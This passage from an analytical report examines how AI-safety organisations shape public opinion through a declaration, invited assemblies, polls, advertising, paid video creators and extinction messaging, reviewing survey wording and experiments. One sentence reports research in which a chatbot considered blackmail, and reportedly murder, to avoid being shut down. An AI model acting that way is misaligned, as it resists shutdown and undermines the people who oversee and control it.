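| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Control over personal data; no legal personhood for AI |
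| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; independent safety standards |

The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. Three principles deal most directly with catastrophic risk: the ban on superintelligence, the demand for off-switches, and a rule against systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A generous count would add three on human control and oversight, one on keeping humanity's future options open, and one proposing criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. That makes eight of the 33 principles, or about a quarter. This count is probably too high, since human control could also mean that a person reviews an automated decision about a loan.

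The declaration devotes one group of principles to concentrated power, and three principles mention children. Work appears in only one principle, on democratic control over major changes to society, though another calls for sharing AI's economic benefits. No principle mentions the environment or discrimination, which has been central to research on AI ethics. Ethics researchers could reasonably object to these gaps, but family life, privacy and corporate liability take up more of the declaration than extinction does.

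The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of trade unions, noticed the lack of attention to work. Its supplementary statement appears below the principles on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Tech Institute supported the spirit of the principles but wanted work at the centre of any debate about AI. It also wanted stronger bargaining rights and protection for workers' civil rights, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The OECD says an assembly's final report should include minority views, and the Future of Life Institute did something similar by publishing this statement.

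The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble alone and labels it as its own work in *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a web page about the meeting. The preamble is the best guide to the sponsor's priorities because no guest had to agree to it. It warns of a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and positions of authority. The dangers it lists include threats to national security, privacy, democracy, childhood and faith. It adds that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity. This comes close to an extinction scenario, but the warning is about what some people want, not about an AI that escapes control and kills everyone.

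A critic might argue, with some justification, that the institute now uses more popular worries to promote its main demand. The principle on superintelligence closely follows the wording of a statement the institute had published in October 2025, so on this point the guests adopted the sponsor's existing position. People endorse the declaration as a whole, so a parent who signs because of manipulative chatbots also adds a name to the campaign against superintelligence, even though signatories accept only the "spirit" of the principles.

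This would still differ from the fault critics usually allege, because the sponsor gave present harms most of the space and may have used them to win support for a policy against catastrophe. The package has attracted a wide range of people, and by late 2026 the declaration had 908 individual signatories and the support of 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed it even though the industry was absent from New Orleans.

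### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The institute says the event brought together more than 650 "leaders & advocates". The assembly was meant to convince Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named 12 of the speakers the day before:

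- the politicians Bernie Sanders, Marsha Blackburn, Greg Casar and Alex Bores;
- Steve Bannon;
- Randi Weingarten, the president of a teachers' union;
- Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot;
- the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt;
- Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals;
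- Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic over his fears about safety.

This list is politically varied, but only Coxon came from an AI laboratory, and nobody on it was there to argue that the dangers were exaggerated or that regulation would do harm. Other speakers, including more union leaders, took part, so the full programme may have been a little broader.

Several speakers came to discuss harms that had already occurred. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from chatbots and social media. Weingarten praised an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. Curi reports that some speakers planned to focus on worries about jobs, mental health and child safety, which they thought could sway voters in the midterm elections.

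Sanders connected these worries to a much more drastic policy. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), he warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon said that Congress would be too slow and that the president should act by executive order or similar means. Both men wanted stronger control of AI, the cause the institute had brought people together to support. But Sanders had announced a bill with the same aims earlier that month, so the assembly gave him an audience for a position he already held.

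### Why an invited assembly is not a mini-public

The Washington event had almost nothing in common with the Swiss one beyond the subject of AI, though the word "assembly" can make them sound alike. The Swiss members were chosen by lottery and spent four days learning and deliberating before they voted on proposals. In Washington, the institute brought together leaders and advocates for a day of speeches in support of a cause.

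Selection by lot stops the organiser from picking people who already agree. The method is imperfect, since the Swiss volunteers had more formal education than the other people who answered the questionnaire, and the organisers had to correct for that in the draw. But nobody could have filled the Swiss assembly with supporters of a new AI law by choosing whom to invite. The guests in New Orleans ranged from the left to the religious right, which made their agreement politically impressive. Their agreement is still weak evidence of public opinion, because an organiser can find people on both left and right who already want tighter rules.

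Guests at an invited meeting also speak for organisations. A union president answers to members and has a settled policy on AI, and would find it awkward to change position during the meeting. Members of a mini-public speak only for themselves, and organisers expect some of them to change their minds. The institute can fairly cite the declaration as evidence of a broad coalition, but not of what Americans would conclude after hearing both sides.

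The institute published a poll alongside the declaration and ran advertisements in the same period, but these raise separate issues of question wording and persuasion. Its two gatherings were openly campaign events. The standards for expert panels would apply in full if the institute ever paid for a citizens' jury.

### How to audit a panel

The Swiss and EU panels suggest four things to check when a sponsor, safety-aligned or not, presents a panel's conclusions as the view of informed citizens.

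- Affiliations: list every speaker's employer, funders and role in the project, and count them by sector, as Petit and Oleart did. The list should include the organisers' own staff. For a panel on AI it also needs a column for each speaker's published position on catastrophic risk, since experts from five different universities may all hold the same view.
- Speaking time: add up the minutes for each subject, including films, demonstrations and answers to questions, and note when they came. A critic who speaks after members have drafted their proposals has less influence than one who speaks on the first morning.
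- Who chose the speakers: find out who drew up the list and whether the sponsor could veto a name. Ask for the reason behind every later change, particularly one that followed criticism from members, as in Belgium.
- Whether members could call their own: record which speakers they asked for, who refused and how soon the others appeared. If members asked for a trade unionist or for somebody who doubts that AI could cause extinction, and the organisers never found one, the auditor knows which view was missing.

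## Is the case stronger for opinion polls and campaigns?

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its declaration. Respondents read statements on a screen and said which they preferred or agreed with, without attending a lecture or questioning an expert. In a poll, the wording provides much of the information and framing that briefings and speakers provide in a citizens' jury, so a sponsor who writes the questions controls almost everything respondents see. Safety-aligned groups have commissioned several polls about AI and have also paid for advertisements and videos meant to persuade. Critics therefore have much more to examine in polls and campaigns than in citizens' juries.

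### How a question can lead

In a forced pair, respondents have to choose between two statements, as participants did in the wiki-survey for OpenAI. The technique can be used honestly, but a pollster can also bias the choice by putting everything attractive into one statement and everything unattractive into the other. Neither statement then suits someone who wants strict rules for children's chatbots and few rules for medical research.

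Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement largely regardless of its content, particularly when the subject is unfamiliar. A pollster who asks people whether they agree that AI is dangerous will probably find more fear than one who asks whether AI is dangerous or safe. If every statement in a survey favours regulation, the bias raises measured support for regulation on every one.

The order of the questions also matters. Respondents who have just answered three questions about extinction are likely to have it in mind when asked what the government's priority for AI should be, so a careful pollster asks the general question first.

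Here is one question about regulation in two invented forms:

- Neutral: "Should the government have more rules for companies that develop AI, fewer rules, or about as many as now? Or are you not sure?"
- Leading: "Leading scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Do you agree that the government should act now to bring AI companies under control?"

The leading version of the question starts with extinction, cites experts on only one side and invites people to agree. "Act now" could mean anything from labelling AI-made pictures to closing AI laboratories, so the sponsor can decide afterwards what the public supported.

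People can give worried answers even to neutrally worded questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. It rotated the order of the first two answers and offered "not sure" as an option. Fewer jobs were expected by 71 per cent and more jobs by 5 per cent, while 14 per cent were not sure. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions. A pollster who leaves that option out may record their uncertainty as opinion. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when.

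### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known dispute over wording concerns a survey of AI researchers, not the public. AI Impacts, a research group, asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. It received answers from 2,778 people who had presented or published work at leading AI conferences, and half of them gave 5 per cent or more. In January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

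Some researchers told Scientific American that the survey was biased toward alarm. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and critics suspected that effective altruist views had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher expects.

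Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did answer the survey, but later regretted it. He thought it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the sample for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well have put present harms first.

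Katja Grace, who led the research at AI Impacts, replied that it matters whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though not every survey needs to focus on it. She also said that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than outsiders assumed, and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against extinction. In May 2026 she recommended a podcast version of what she called "my case for AI x-risk" (Grace, 2026, *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*), but holding that view does not prevent a researcher from asking about the risk fairly.

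Dietterich's objection to the assumption is only partly convincing. It is reasonable to ask what would happen if such a machine existed, as long as anyone who reports the answer also reports the condition. The headlines are harder to defend, because they dropped the alternative of disempowerment and treated the midpoint of the researchers' answers as a belief they all shared. The survey also calls for caution. Only about 14 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those most interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer.

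The critics have shown that AI Impacts took money from the movement, but not that a funder wrote, requested or approved any question. The public learned of the survey through the press, and a journalist with more space could have explained what the 5 per cent meant.

### Questions from safety-aligned pollsters

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that wants stricter controls on advanced AI, reported in 2023 that 86 per cent of the voters it polled believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76 per cent believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The words "could" and "eventually" make these statements very easy to accept, since someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in the next three centuries can honestly agree with them.

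The same group found that 70 per cent agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording nearly matches a statement that the Center for AI Safety, another safety organisation, had published that year for experts to sign. People's tendency to agree with poll statements probably raised the figure, and respondents could agree without ranking extinction above any present harm. Among the polls by safety-aligned groups, these questions fit the critics' accusation best, because they are about extinction and their wording encourages respondents to express alarm.

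*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a Future of Life Institute online survey from February 2026, which asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two overall visions for AI. In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrated power. It also promises protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. In Statement B, AI progresses quickly with few heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80 per cent to 10.

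The wording of this pair favours Statement A. Statement A combines at least half a dozen popular goals, and a parent who cares only about children's safety would choose it as readily as someone who fears a machine takeover. Statement B describes a way of developing AI but, in the institute's summary, gives no reason to want it. A supporter of rapid development would probably have mentioned new medicines, higher wages or competition with China. It would have been fairer to let an opponent of regulation write Statement B. The institute presented the result as 80 per cent support for keeping humans in charge, with oversight, limits and accountability, and called it "a clear public mandate".

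The poll's margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. Sampling error could not explain a 70-point gap, but pollsters cannot calculate the effect of a one-sided question in the same way.

The institute also asked respondents to choose between narrower pairs of options. Seventy-seven per cent wanted people to decide what to delegate to AI and to be able to stop it, while 11 per cent preferred to give AI more independence to gain speed and scale. The majority on monopolies was 69 per cent to 16. The institute separately asked respondents whether they agreed with individual principles, most of which called for new restrictions or duties.

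One of those principles was the declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence, with which 69 per cent agreed and 9 per cent disagreed. This was the institute's most distinctive demand, and it tied for the lowest support among the results the institute reported. By comparison, 77 per cent agreed with restrictions on exploiting children, and 83 per cent with having a way to shut down powerful systems.

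None of the poll results the institute describes concern extinction, though a few of the declaration's principles on dangerous systems come close to the subject. Chatbots, children, relationships and legal liability get far more attention. The institute wrote a poll that favoured regulation, partly by emphasising present harms. Its poll the previous autumn, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), focused more on future systems but covered their benefits as well as their risks.

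Groups with other priorities also put frightening examples into their questions. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon be used dangerously, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, and 63 per cent said yes. A respondent worried only about blackmail would have given the same answer as one worried about nuclear war.

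### What independent pollsters found

Several 2026 polls by other organisations show about as much concern as those by safety-aligned sponsors, which suggests that the sponsors' wording alone did not create these majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The answer options were balanced, with two levels of concern and two of unconcern. But "could potentially" is as vague as the AI Policy Institute's wording, so the total of 73 per cent does not measure how many Americans expect AI to kill them.

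Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose human misuse and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. A campaigner could accurately report the 73 per cent but omit this result, giving a misleading picture of what people fear most.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the results of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave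 high importance to limiting environmental damage and to economic growth.

The figure for human control is close to the 77 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's narrower pair of options, even though the Associated Press did not make people choose between control and speed. The institute clearly did not invent public support for human control. But the similarity between the polls is weaker evidence of how strongly people hold the view, because respondents can call every goal important without giving anything up. "Human control" may also mean only that a person checks a machine's decision, as in the declaration.

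The polls differ more on stopping development. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings do not contradict the institute's 69 per cent, because a person could consistently support a ban on superintelligence and only a slowdown for other powerful AI. But they suggest that many people who agree to a prohibition would choose something milder if a pollster offered it.

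Agreement between sponsors cannot show where the concern came from, either, because a successful campaign would raise the figures in everyone's polls, including Quinnipiac's. Several of the 2026 polls appeared in September or October, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in which millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers discuss the probability of extinction. Some of the concern the pollsters measured may have been a reaction to that week's news.

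In Pew's regular surveys, the proportion of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, before Coxon's resignation. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT but coincided with the pause letter, so the figures can't separate the effects of the technology from those of the campaign. Over the next three years, safety groups expanded their outreach and overall concern barely moved, which is difficult to reconcile with David Sacks's theory that effective altruist billionaires caused the public's distrust.

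Fear of extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the proportion of liberals concerned that AI could end the human race rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the proportion of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Safety groups recruited prominent conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck in this period. If the groups' campaigns caused the overall rise, they had little success among conservatives. Political hostility to technology companies allied with President Trump might explain the pattern at least as well as the campaigns do.

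Voters who believe AI could kill everyone do not necessarily make it a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A sponsor that wanted voters to treat extinction as their top issue had made little progress by June 2026.

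### An effective altruist group with lower figures

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 to test whether recent YouGov and Monmouth poll results would hold if the questions were worded differently. Several did not, and Rethink Priorities often found less fear than the independent pollsters had.

YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without a time limit. Seventeen per cent said very likely and 27 per cent said somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities set time limits, 9 per cent thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI, which came last of the five specific threats. Seventy-two per cent worried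 little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

| Pollster | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% said it could |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
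| Jain, 2026 | Likelihood of extinction from AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |

The dates and samples differ, so wording cannot explain every gap in the table. But three of the figures come from the same people in the same survey, and they range from 4 to 22 per cent. A sponsor could exaggerate or minimise the fear of extinction by choosing which honest question to ask.

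Rethink Priorities made similar changes to a question about pausing AI research. In one version, YouGov had told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter. Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" leaders and added the view of others who disagreed. It found 51 per cent in favour of a pause, compared with 58 to 61 per cent in YouGov's versions. YouGov still found 60 per cent support in a version that included a short opposing statement, so the extra balance may not explain the whole difference.

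The results differed most on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Only 9 per cent of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with 48 per cent of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, a phrase that may bring hostile robots to mind. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described it more plainly as technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images. Rethink Priorities also offered a finer scale of answers than Monmouth, so the description of AI may not be the only reason for the gap.

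The group found lower figures on some questions but a higher one on regulation. Seventy per cent of its respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while Monmouth had found 55 per cent support with similar wording. But if EA-linked pollsters always inflated the fear of extinction, this survey's figure for that fear should have been much higher than 4 per cent.

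The group had a practical reason to be accurate. It published the results on the effective altruism movement's forum and advised readers that extreme positions on AI risk might have little mass appeal. Campaigners planning a strategy need to know what people think, whereas a group publishing a poll to impress legislators has more to gain from a large majority. A sponsor's purpose for a poll may therefore be a better warning sign of bias than its membership of a movement.

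### Complaints about other sponsors

People with no connection to AI safety have faced the same accusation. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, published a 2026 survey about AI and the cost of living. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of the technology industry, attacked the survey in *Polling as Propaganda*.

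Blue Rose asked people to choose between help for American workers, even if it limited technology companies' profits, and incentives for those companies, even if they eliminated jobs. The foundation called this a false choice, because technology that raises productivity can also raise living standards. Blue Rose also described an economy "already rigged for the elite" before measuring agreement. It then tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, a figure the foundation says has no credible basis.

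The foundation also objected to the choice of headline. Blue Rose emphasised that 69 per cent of Americans expected a superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to a near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI. Blue Rose was trying to help Democrats win elections, so it had its own reason to highlight frightening results about advanced AI.

Part of this criticism is a disagreement about economics, and the foundation has its own policies to promote. But its complaint about the forced choice is sound and applies equally to the Future of Life Institute's two visions. Both sponsors set the public against an unappealing account of the companies' interests. The resemblance suggests the institute's poll was ordinary advocacy polling, though that does not make it a good guide to public opinion.

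### A safety group's advice to talk about jobs

Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that AI safety organisations study which messages persuade the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, has published one such study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In it, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigners should begin with everyday concerns.

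They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. There were 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating everything highly. Jobs scored best, followed by children, and existential risk scored worst.

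As in the survey for OpenAI, the scores are only relative, so an extinction message could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health. Respondents were judging what might make them sign a petition or contact a politician, and people don't always predict that well.

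Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in messages about AI. They also note that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", while interest surged after news about chatbots and suicide. That was in 2025. The panic over Coxon's resignation the following September showed that extinction could attract enormous attention, but a week of attention doesn't show that it could sustain a political movement.

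The paper counts against the idea that safety-aligned groups always want to lead their publicity with extinction, but it also explains why they might emphasize other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs or children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help control catastrophic risks. They describe this route as plausible but not guaranteed to work.

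They warn that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions", such as age restrictions on chatbots. That result could disappoint an organisation trying to prevent extinction, but it may be the main thing that a parent whose child has become dependent on a chatbot wants from the campaign.

### The "Protect What's Human" campaign

The Future of Life Institute launched its largest known advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) says in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the campaign will cost up to $8 million and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That maximum is about four times the combined published grants for deliberation from Jaan Tallinn and the institute, so television is a better place to look for the institute's influence on the public than citizens' assemblies.

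*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our anxiety about AI", 2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, describes two of the advertisements, *Wisdom* and *Hands*. They show almost no technology. They show children on bicycles, a young man with a guitar, farmers, carpenters and young parents, and end with the message that human hands built America. The launch announcement quoted Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who later spoke at the institute's assembly in Washington.

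When the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, presented the declaration in March, he raised similar concerns about harm to children, lost jobs and extraordinary power in the hands of a few billionaires. Someone could watch these advertisements and read his statement without learning that the institute fears human extinction. The campaign is plainly meant to influence opinion, but it does not put extinction ahead of present harms.

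Like the declaration, it does raise the suspicion that the institute is using those harms to win support for a ban on superintelligence. A voter moved by an advertisement about family life may not realise that the sponsor has this aim. Weiss-Blatt found a similar pattern in old effective altruist posts, with malaria nets instead of family life.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is incomplete. A group can worry both about chatbots that harm teenagers and about extinction. The institute is working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which would do little to stop a superintelligent machine. Some laws, such as those imposing liability for dangerous products, would serve both aims. A better test will come when the aims conflict. Critics will have much stronger evidence if the institute opposes a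 useful child-safety law because it contains no controls on advanced AI, or stops working on child safety after winning those controls.

The campaign could also harm the other causes it invokes. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that the money behind rival camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now tend either to embrace AI safety or to push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hickok is not hostile to the institute, whose declaration her organisation endorsed.

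### Paid creators

Campaigners who pay online creators have been much more direct about extinction. ControlAI, a British safety group, sponsored videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the group's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. A sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

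These payments are the best evidence that safety-aligned sponsors bring extinction scenarios to a mass audience. View counts do not show how many people changed their minds, however. Not every sponsored creator adopts the sponsor's beliefs, and Hank Green of *SciShow* said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Other recipients mostly discuss jobs or the behaviour of existing systems.

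The competition for attention still rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described making one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. It attracted few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Creators whose income depends on audience size have a reason to make such changes even if no sponsor asks for them.

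Disclosure makes a large difference to how viewers can judge such work, because those who read it know whose argument they are hearing. The video channel Rational Animations explains that it made *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, its film about extinction, with ControlAI, whose chief executive helped write the script.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, described a very different offer in a video on 5 September 2026. According to 虎嗅网, a lobbying organisation offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. It had already written the script, chosen the papers for her to cite and decided how frightened she should look. It would not tell her who was paying, and she turned the offer down.

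Nobody has named the payer or traced the money. It could have come from a safety-aligned sponsor, but Hossenfelder's account does not establish that. She also said that people pay for optimistic messages about AI, and that most such deals are never disclosed. The industry-linked group Build American AI, for instance, offered creators $5,000 a video to say that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race.

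## Does hearing about extinction change what people conclude?

A sponsored video steers viewers only if it changes what some of them think, however many people watch it. It could make them more worried about extinction, less worried about present harms, or both. Critics tend to conflate these two changes, but either can happen without the other. A woman who leaves a lecture afraid of superintelligent AI may care just as much as before about the software that rejected her job application, or care more because she now distrusts the companies behind it. Her priorities could still shift, because her fear of extinction could grow to exceed her concern about hiring software even if that concern never shrank.

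### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's opinions changed after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 180 people came on 11 March 2026 to hear him discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harvard's science division and library hosted the talk with the Harvard Book Store, and the hosts advertised it mainly to the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the store's mailing list.

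Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, and so may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Listeners therefore heard some counterarguments, but the only invited speaker was Soares, who believed the extinction claim in his book's title.

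Before and after the event, people answered the same questions anonymously on their phones. In a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded. They also said how confident they were, and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. After the event, they reported how much they had known about the subject before that day.

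Eighty-nine people completed both surveys. Of these, 54 chose the same probability range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but only because the middle response moved up one range and each range is 20 points wide. Agreement that extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

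| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most. All the groups had arrived with similar estimates, so the differences emerged during the evening. The fall among experts amounts to two people out of ten. The familiarity ratings are also a little uncertain, because people gave them after an hour of argument that could have changed how much they thought they had known.

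Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up, at the rate observed, than if moves up and down were equally common, so chance is a poor explanation. But they had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering a question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. A second audience could have heard a sceptic or a debate and then answered the same questions.

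They interpret the results as "belief updating", partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But someone misled by a one-sided talk would probably feel more confident too.

The audience was also unusual in that 93 per cent agreed with the global-priority statement before Soares spoke, compared with only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study shows that some people who choose to attend such a talk come away more worried, particularly if the subject is fairly new to them, but not how much a randomly selected group's views would have changed. A jury would probably contain more newcomers, which suggests a larger effect, but the newcomers at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with that title and may have been unusually open to persuasion.

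The result doesn't contradict campaigners who think extinction messages fail, because Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would move people to act, whereas the Harvard audience only had to give an opinion. Soares was also measuring the persuasiveness of his own talk. Nobody asked the audience about discrimination, fraud or jobs, so the study can't show whether fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms.

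### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. The paper, by two political scientists in Zurich, describes three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research, and the samples were balanced by ideology and gender.

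A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

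The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
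|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction. Belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm either rose or stayed the same. In the third experiment, people still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

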